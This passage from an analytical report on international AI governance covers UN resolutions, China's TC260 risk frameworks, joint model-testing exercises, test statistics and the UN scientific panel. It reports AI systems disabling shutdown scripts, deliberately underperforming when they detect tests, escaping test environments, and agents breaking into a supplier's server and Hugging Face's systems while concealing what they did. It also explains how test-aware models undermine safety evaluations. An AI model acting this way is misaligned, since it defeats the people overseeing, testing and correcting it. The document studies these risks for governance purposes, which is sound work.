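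**Deployment.** An attacker can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The agencies advise providers to put controls on the query interface that detect and block such attempts. A provider might, for instance, investigate an account that asks far more questions than any ordinary customer. Attackers can spread their questions over hundreds of accounts, so the controls make copying slower and more expensive but do not rule it out.

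**Operation.** A system that was secure at launch may not stay secure. If a company uses a model to filter malicious email, for example, attackers may gradually find wording that gets through. The company may notice this change if it logs the model's inputs and measures its outputs. The agencies also advise treating a major update like a new version and testing it again, because new data or a new prompt can change how the system behaves. The logs need protection too, since they may contain users' private information.

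Engineers could use this advice at once, unlike most of what the period's diplomacy produced. It covers secure AI far better than controllable AI. The agencies left tests for safety and fairness outside the guidelines, a distinction that is harder to make in Chinese because *anquan* means both safety and security. But little in the text depends on a country's politics, and a Chinese bank that uses AI needs the same four safeguards as a British one.

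### Two UN resolutions compared

The Bletchley meeting included fewer than thirty countries, and the cyber agencies' group was even smaller. The United States took the subject to all 193 members of the UN General Assembly. The negotiations there lasted nearly four months (Sullivan, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had sought China's support since December. Her diplomats accepted comments from 120 countries. Developing countries secured wording on the threat to jobs and on the electricity and broadband that people need before they can use AI.

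China became a co-sponsor of the American resolution only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). On 1 July 2024, just over three months after adopting the American resolution, the Assembly adopted a Chinese one on capacity building, which the United States co-sponsored. Its first sponsors, listed in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), are mostly developing countries. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were early sponsors of both resolutions, so the two groups of supporters were not opposing camps.

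The table compares two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* and *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. The numbers in brackets are paragraph numbers.

| Subject | March 2024, led by the United States | July 2024, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that speeds up development (2) | Help for developing countries to build up their AI capacity (1) |
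| Digital divides | A resolve to bridge them (1) | The same resolve in the same words (1) |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law (5) | States must respect human rights (3), with no call to stop using any system |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data, including during tests (6e, 6j) | No mention |
| Testing and incidents | Tests before release, and ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and incidents (6b, 6c) | No clause |
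| Human oversight | Review of automated decisions, or redress for people they harm (6k) | No clause |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" (4) | "On mutually agreed terms", with voluntary joint laboratories and training centres (5) |
| Equality between states | Fair access to the benefits of AI (4) | "Equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI (preamble) |
| Business conditions | More collaboration towards a "non-discriminatory business environment" (9) | A direct call on the international community to provide one (6) |
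| Follow-up | No report from the Secretary-General | A report on the difficulties of developing countries (15) |

The American resolution, from March, is mostly about how to make AI trustworthy and includes several clauses on checking a model before release, though it also has a long paragraph on aid. The Chinese resolution, from July, is almost entirely about who gets to use AI and has no clauses on checking a model before release. It uses the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy systems but leaves out the words "privacy preserving". The July resolution is more useful to a government deciding what help to ask for, though neither resolution contains a sum of money or names a donor. Under both, the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it by not agreeing to the terms.

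China left much of its own doctrine out of the July resolution. The terms "controllable", "sovereignty", "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative but not in the resolution. The closest equivalent is a mild statement of concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder cooperation on AI. China probably could have won a vote with the harsher language, given its support among developing countries, but it seems to have preferred a text that the United States could sponsor.

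Lederer (2024) reports in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its role. He then attacked a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, which he said would not foster an inclusive business environment. He was referring to the July resolution, but the March resolution, which Washington drafted, contains nearly the same phrase about business. Each government evidently thought it could accept the phrase without changing its policy.

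Both resolutions exclude military AI. Neither mentions loss of control, which many of the same governments had raised in writing at Bletchley five months before the March resolution was adopted without a vote. Widening the group from 28 countries to 193 brought in the states with most to gain from cheap access to AI, and the text shifted towards their concerns. These states had good reason to want their concerns addressed, but the text largely left out the frontier risks.

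The Assembly adopts a text without a vote when no member insists on one. A state may dislike a paragraph and still let it pass because it creates no obligation. The American lawyers' note points out that the March resolution contains no rules and no plan for a treaty or a governing body, and Bloomberg called China's resolution "largely symbolic". Still, the consensus shows that Washington accepted unequal access as a proper subject for AI diplomacy, and that Beijing accepted trustworthiness and human rights as part of the definition of good AI. In the year of their first formal talks on AI, neither government tried to stop the other from leading.

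### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024, UN members agreed on the *Global Digital Compact*, which covers digital technology in general, from internet access to data. One of its five objectives is about AI. Governments promised to create an independent scientific panel on AI, with members from all regions, to assess risks and opportunities. They also promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to companies and civil society as well as states, which would take place alongside existing UN meetings.

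In the Compact, governments also committed to promoting "robust human oversight" of AI and called on standards bodies to write compatible standards. They said AI governance needs a "multi-stakeholder approach", a term closer to Western wording than to China's, since China usually prefers states to make the rules. They asked the Secretary-General to propose options for voluntary funding of training, computing and data for developing countries, taking into account an earlier proposal for a Global Fund on AI, which the Compact does not create.

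A government that fails to do its part faces no penalty, but the Assembly will hold a high-level review during its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027, using a progress report by the Secretary-General. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* reports complaints that each revision made the wording vaguer to secure consensus, and that the objectives have too weak a basis in human rights law.

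### Whether the declarations were empty

Few if any clauses in the seven texts would stop a government or company from doing what it wanted. Most of the texts attach no consequence to a breach, and the one sanction, in the Hiroshima process, applies only if someone discovers that a company's report was false. The qualifiers are so broad that a breach would often be hard to recognise.

Governments can also change their position easily, because these texts ask little of them. The United States backed the Bletchley Declaration and led the first UN resolution on AI, but in 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* says the second Trump administration appears to have departed from its predecessor's approach to international institutions, and describes China's position at the UN as broadly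 consistent.

The defence of these declarations is that they gave officials a reason to meet again and a mandate to build something, and were never meant to restrain anyone by themselves. This is plainly true of the Global Digital Compact. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the General Assembly settled how the scientific panel and the dialogue would work in August 2025, and traces both bodies to the Compact's promise of September 2024. The OECD's reporting system likewise began as a promise in the Hiroshima code.

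Some of the institutions credited to declarations did not depend on them. Britain presented its AI Safety Institute alongside the Bletchley Declaration, but could have launched this national body without any other country's signature. The UN Secretary-General had already set up an advisory body on AI, which published an interim report three months before the first resolution. Governments were alarmed by the speed of progress in AI and would probably have created some institutions without any declarations, though perhaps not ones that included both China and the United States.

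The commitments that produced results specified a task, a person to do it and a deadline. Under the Compact, the President of the General Assembly had to appoint two officials, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to negotiate the details of the panel within a year. Every delegation would have noticed if nobody had appointed them, whereas no one can say when a state has failed to "enhance" cooperation or "promote" trustworthy AI. This suggests that a vague agreement is worth having when it includes at least one specific administrative instruction. The instruction on the panel was strong enough to survive the change in US policy, since the Assembly settled the panel's terms months after the United States had refused to sign in Paris.

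## Turning principles into tests: Chinese risk frameworks and joint evaluations, 2024–2026

Engineers can't test whether a model is "controllable" until someone defines what it has to do. The closest thing to an official Chinese definition is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. One of the committee's concerns is whether people can interrupt a model. Testers can check this by ordering a running model to stop, repeatedly and in different circumstances, and recording whether it does. Other risks on TC260's list correspond to "secure" (stolen weights, poisoned training data and malicious instructions slipped into a model's input) and "reliable" (invented answers and bad decisions in unfamiliar conditions).

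Someone still has to choose and run the tests and set the pass marks. China has begun to do this at home, while Britain, Japan, Singapore and other countries have tested models together without China.

### Three versions of China's framework

TC260 has published a version of the framework every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. It wrote the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. It developed the third with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

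| | 1.0 (9 September 2024) | 2.0 (15 September 2025) | 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Flaws in the technology; dangers in its use | Adds "derivative" risks to society, such as job losses | Same three classes, with separate entries for AI agents and robots |
| Loss of control | A possibility for the future | A new principle on preventing it | Behaviour that some models have already shown |
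| Cyber misuse | Attacks by people using AI | Attacks by people using AI | Also attacks by agents that nobody told to attack |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | More attention to misuse of downloaded models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Main additions | Registration of systems above a capability threshold | Grading of risk; circuit breakers under human authority | A risk-management framework for agents; supervised trials ("sandboxes") |
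| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

TC260's treatment of loss of control changed the most. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, described version 1.0 as the first Chinese framework of its kind to deal substantially with frontier risks. But version 1.0 still made loss of control sound remote. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* summarises that risk as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control, and calls version 1.0 as a whole closer to a "declaration". When TC260 added its principle on loss of control in 2025, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary reported by China Daily.

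By 2026 TC260 was describing things that models had reportedly done, which is much more specific than demanding that AI be *kekong*. Some models had rewritten or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others had detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or had broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. In its preface, TC260 adds that AI has started to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether its pace and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

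TC260 now expects that people with little skill will launch complex cyberattacks by describing them in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It also describes an agent that is given a legitimate task and decides on its own to attack another system. This is the case of the agent that entered the supplier's server, and the UN norms hardly cover it.

TC260 criticises both closed and open models. Outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards, while anyone who downloads an open model can weaken or remove them. A Chinese television interview about version 3.0, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), mentions new "red lines" for people who download and use open models. These may restrain a Chinese company, but nobody can enforce them against someone abroad who has already downloaded the model. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on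 Open-Weight Models?* that Xi called for open source and for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them.

Other entries would be hard for other countries to adopt. TC260 lists the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software as a safety risk. If the United States adopted the framework as it stands, it would be agreeing that its chip policy makes AI less safe. TC260 also includes "illegal information" among the outputs an attacker might extract from a model, and in China that category includes political speech. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the party's attention to "information content risks" in version 2.0 as unwavering.

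### What Chinese law requires

The framework is voluntary, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A Chinese developer that ignores it therefore takes a risk of uncertain size.

China's binding rules are older and mostly concern other dangers. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) reports that the 2023 measures on generative AI limit algorithmic manipulation, synthetic media and unsafe training practices. Companies must also register many public chatbots, and officials inspect their training data, algorithms and safety controls. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that the regulator could add tests of dangerous cyber abilities to this procedure without any new legal theory. It would need only standards for which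 models to examine and what evidence to demand.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening the monitoring, assessment and supervision of risks. China has preferred to add clauses on AI to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the article as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers and does not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks. TC260's guidelines on emergency response, published in September 2025, are more practical, since they set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents.

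Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the internet regulator, told state television that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safeguards. The interview appears in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same broadcast, Li Yangchun, of a state cyberspace institute, described a three-layer assessment system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Both may be right if the system exists but lacks some of the tests. Wang's remark is more informative because officials seldom admit gaps on state television.

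Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the Chinese leadership worries about AI weakening the party's command over information and social order more than about losing control of AI itself. Lee, who works for an American group concerned with US-China competition, cites a September 2026 essay in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* offers some support for this view. It reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

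A weak point in Lee's argument, which Lee partly concedes, is that the internet regulator that polices content also supervises TC260, which wrote the warnings about models that resist shutdown. So concern about control over machines has reached at least one part of the security bureaucracy. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks the government has put AI safety much higher on its agenda but hasn't made up its mind about it. This view fits the documents better than either of the more confident readings.

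### Who tests models in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body China presents abroad. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the founding to June 2025, but that is when Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) described the association to foreign readers in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". CnAISDA is an association of existing institutions, whereas Britain built a single government institute with its own testers.

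Much of the public evidence about Chinese testing comes from other organisations. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, which has published an AI safety benchmark since 2024. The benchmark at first tested mainly for harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. In February 2026 CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a lesser priority also tested coding models, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

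Concordia AI runs a platform for monitoring frontier risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to the headline of its August update, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. China clearly has people who can test models and will publish unwelcome results.

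### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them and does not appear in the published lists of participants in the network's joint tests. There is no sign that it has joined since.

The network changed its name and mandate when it met in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It dropped the word "safety" and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. UK AISI explains in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation. Its members compare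 methods and write guidance, but they cannot approve a model or keep one off the market.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have since met in Seoul, and the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out their best practice for automated tests, from defining the aim of an evaluation to selecting the tests. A laboratory in Beijing can follow this public guidance, but Chinese testers who think it is wrong can't change it through the network because China is not a member.

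### The joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. Members tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. They ran the tests on Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect software platforms. The network recorded how each member had worked so that members could see how differences in method affected the results. Members also had to debug code together, and may have learned more from that than from the scores.

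The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The testers translated prompts into ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, and put more than 6,000 of them to two open-weight models. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the separate AI model that graded the answers, when the testers compared it with human reviewers. The languages also included Mandarin and Cantonese, although no institute from mainland China took part.

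In July 2025 the members turned to agents, testing them for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants used both open and closed models with tasks from public benchmarks. They were again mainly interested in the method, because agents are harder to test than chatbots. A grader can read a chatbot's answer, but an agent may take fifty steps, and one of them can be dangerous even if the final result is harmless.

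The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not name the United States, although it is a founding member. China's absence is therefore only part of the problem, because the United States, which has most of the leading closed models, also seems to have played little part in the tests after the pilot.

### Why the same model scores differently

Two competent laboratories can test the same model on the same questions and report very different numbers. The simplest reason is that they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20 percent of its tries. A laboratory that allows one try will report a success rate of about 20 percent. A laboratory that allows ten tries and counts the task as solved if any of them works will report about 89 percent, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Both figures are correct,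 but the first is more useful for judging reliability, and the second is closer to what an attacker with time for repeated attempts could achieve.

Testers also choose the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. For agents, they choose the tools and the time limit too. An agent that can run code and search the web will usually do better than the same model without those tools, so a low score may reflect a poor toolkit.

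The grader's mistakes can also distort the results. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, and the grader catches every one but also flags 2 percent of the harmless answers, the laboratory will report a failure rate of about 3 percent, and two thirds of those failures will be false alarms. If the grader reads Telugu less well than English, its false alarms may rise in Telugu, and the model will look less safe in that language even if it behaves identically. This is why the network's comparison of automated and human graders was worthwhile.

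A government that reads "89 percent" in a foreign report therefore learns little unless the testers also publish their settings.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose that a tester orders an agent to stop 300 times, in situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and the agent obeys every time. It may still disobey occasionally. If it ignores the order with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance:

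(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. An agent that ignored one order in a hundred would pass all 300 trials only about 5 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1 percent.

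Whether "probably below 1 percent" is good enough depends on the use. If an operator gives 10,000 such orders a day, as many as 100 could be ignored daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. One failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tests cover only 60 situations, each worded in five ways, and the agent tends to react the same way to all five wordings, the evidence is closer to that from 60 independent trials, and the bound is about 5 percent.

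The bound does not apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. If a model fails on one input in a million, a random test will almost certainly miss that input, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others. Even an attacker who guesses at random has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts against a model with a 1 percent failure rate. Testers therefore also employ people to search for failures, and report how much skill and time they needed. These reports are useful evidence, but they don't set an upper bound, since another team may later find an easier way.

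A model that recognises a test causes a different problem. If it recognises 270 of the 300 trials as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 30 give any evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound is about 10 percent. The tester cannot tell which 30 they were, or whether there were any. Adding trials of the same kind only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested. TC260 therefore had reason to list the validity of safety tests among the things that such models threaten. Testers can make their tests look more like real work and keep watching a model after its release, but neither fully solves the problem.

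### China's call for a common scale

In a July 2026 position paper on AI governance, China called for global standards for grading the risk of AI models. With shared standards, a grade given in one country would be meaningful in another, and a government without its own laboratory could rely on it. Yao presents China's approach, which extends from research and design through to operation, as a model that countries still building their AI capacity could adapt.

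One difficulty is choosing which properties of a system to grade. TC260 grades risk by what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, which suits a regulator of products. But a very capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory might score low on breadth of use and ordinary on type of use, even though someone could steal it and it could break out of a test environment. Grading by dangerous capabilities would put the same model near the top. The choice between these methods determines which companies face the heaviest requirements, so engineers are unlikely to settle it alone.

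Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that Beijing wants an equal seat where governments set the standards. Beijing has a fair complaint that the existing network's guidance could become the world's default without any Chinese contribution. TC260 prefers open platforms such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Other governments worry, just as fairly, that a risk scale drawn up there would treat political speech as a hazard, as Chinese regulators do at home.

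The results are more sensitive than the scale. A detailed report of a cyber test describes what a model can attack and which of its safeguards failed, information a rival's intelligence service would want. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the findings. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst says that China used earlier talks with the United States mainly to gather information, and complains that it often sent diplomats with no technical expertise. Such diplomats would be less able to gather technical secrets, which slightly weakens her first claim where those secrets are concerned.

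Testers could avoid much of this by starting with open-weight models, as the network did in its first two exercises. CAICT and the British institute could each download the same model, run the same tests and compare their scores and settings. A common scale is of little use unless grades from Beijing and London mean the same thing, and this comparison would show whether they do. Neither institute would learn anything about the other country's closed models.

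## The UN panel, the UN dialogue and the AI summits, 2025–2026

Only governments can decide who must test an AI model and who must be told the results, although two laboratories can compare test results without any wider agreement between their governments. From 2025, governments discussed AI at a series of summits, each with a different host, and in two new UN bodies. In both settings, they shifted their attention from the dangers of AI towards who would benefit from it.

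### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

The summits' names reflect the change. Britain's 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was the AI Safety Summit, France's in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and India's in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit.

About sixty countries and organisations signed the Paris declaration, including China, India and the European Union. The first priority it listed was widening access to AI to reduce digital divides. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) described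 Vance's speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, led the American delegation to New Delhi and was blunter than Vance had been in Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold back the spread of the technology. India was meanwhile collecting endorsements for a leaders' statement. The day before the statement was due, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of a "huge consensus" and hoped that more than 80 countries would back it, Common Dreams reported. The statement was meant to set out a shared, non-binding vision, so a government could reject global governance of AI and still endorse it.

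The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty" and promises allies advanced "sovereign AI technologies". China has for years used the word "sovereignty" to argue that each state should govern its own networks and that states should settle common rules at the UN, whereas the United States used it in New Delhi to argue against common rules and for buying American products. Under either version, a country that runs its hospitals on a foreign company's model may still question how much sovereignty it has.

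### How the UN set up its two bodies

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states promised to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both without a vote on 26 August 2025, in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe what happens when developers skip a test but may not tell governments to require it. The Panel synthesises existing research. The resolution gives it no power to examine a model or demand documents from a company, so its knowledge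 of the most advanced systems depends largely on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

The Secretary-General picks the candidates after an open call, giving "due consideration" to government nominees, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. At most four of the forty members can therefore be American or Chinese, although the two countries build the most capable models. The limit protects the Panel from capture by the leading powers, but it also leaves the Panel with less first-hand knowledge of what their laboratories are doing.

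The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alongside another UN event. Governments take part with companies, researchers and civil society, but participants cannot adopt rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

Neither body has its own budget. The UN Secretariat has to support them "within existing resources", and the Assembly invites voluntary contributions from states, foundations and companies. These contributions must be made public, but the resolution does not bar AI developers from helping to fund the Panel that assesses their products.

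Both bodies are also confined to the non-military domain. That limit is awkward in cyberspace, where the same model can find software flaws for a bank or for an army's hackers. A separate UN forum, the Global Mechanism, covers what states do to one another's networks.

### The American objection

The United States let the AI resolution pass in August 2025. The same morning, it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against that text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American statement on the AI resolution. A month later, the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch, the United States spoke out at the Security Council against UN governance of AI, as CSIS recounts.

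The United States forced a vote in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the UN dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

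The resolution does not let the Panel recommend regulations or the Dialogue pass them, so the charge that the UN would "regulate" AI is hard to support. A more plausible American worry is that governments that want binding rules will later quote the Panel, since an official body of scientists can make some policies look reasonable and others reckless without recommending either.

The vote was lopsided, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The 117 supporters were about 61 percent of the membership. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and publish those procedures.

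The panel's 40 places drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that assessments must take account of political realities for governments to use them, but that scientists must be free from political interference to produce credible ones. He thinks the UN's work on climate change and biodiversity shows that a balance is possible, and that institutions decline when they lose it.

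### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue. The central warning on the page introducing the report is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The Panel also says that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence on a fast-moving technology is clear, it may be too late to act.

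Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, went further when the report came out. He said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either by themselves or in the hands of malicious users (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). His statement did not include an estimate of how likely such harm is.

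*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's figures on computing power and AI agents. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The length of software task that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. At that rate, agents would handle tasks about three to eight times as long after another year of the Panel's work.

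The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence, but leaving them out does not make a document neutral. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU and finds that it further obscures the people who design and train the systems. He concedes that the Panel, in a bullet point on page 38, blames most harm on decisions about design and deployment. His complaint matters particularly for controllable AI, because obscuring a model's developers makes it harder to say who should have been able to stop it.

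The Panel's next publication dealt with such a case. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The Panel had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but it published its first brief on this breach instead, on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly.

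*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a 2026 press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions for it: the system has a goal its developers did not want, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He said all three had come together outside a laboratory. The Panel first gave a mundane explanation, that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring.

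None of this binds governments. But the two UN resolutions of 2024 did not mention loss of control, and the UN now has a definition of it that a Chinese official who asks for *kekong* (controllable) AI could accept without much trouble. The Panel is non-prescriptive, but it came close to a recommendation when it pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as practices to adapt.

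### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States had called the Dialogue an overreach but sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments at the UN represent developing countries, and those with few computers and no AI companies to supervise will naturally ask for computers before safety tests.

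EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, compares the delegations' statements. It finds that access to the technology was the only theme they shared, and that they contained very little on how to keep AI from threatening peace or security. Delegations disagreed about human rights. The EU and Australia wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". Uruguay's delegation delivered that statement (Group of 77, 2026), but Uruguay's own statement did ground AI in human rights law. The omission evidently reflects the bloc's need for wording that all its members will accept, and some members would have said more.

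The product of the two days was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity, and not only access.
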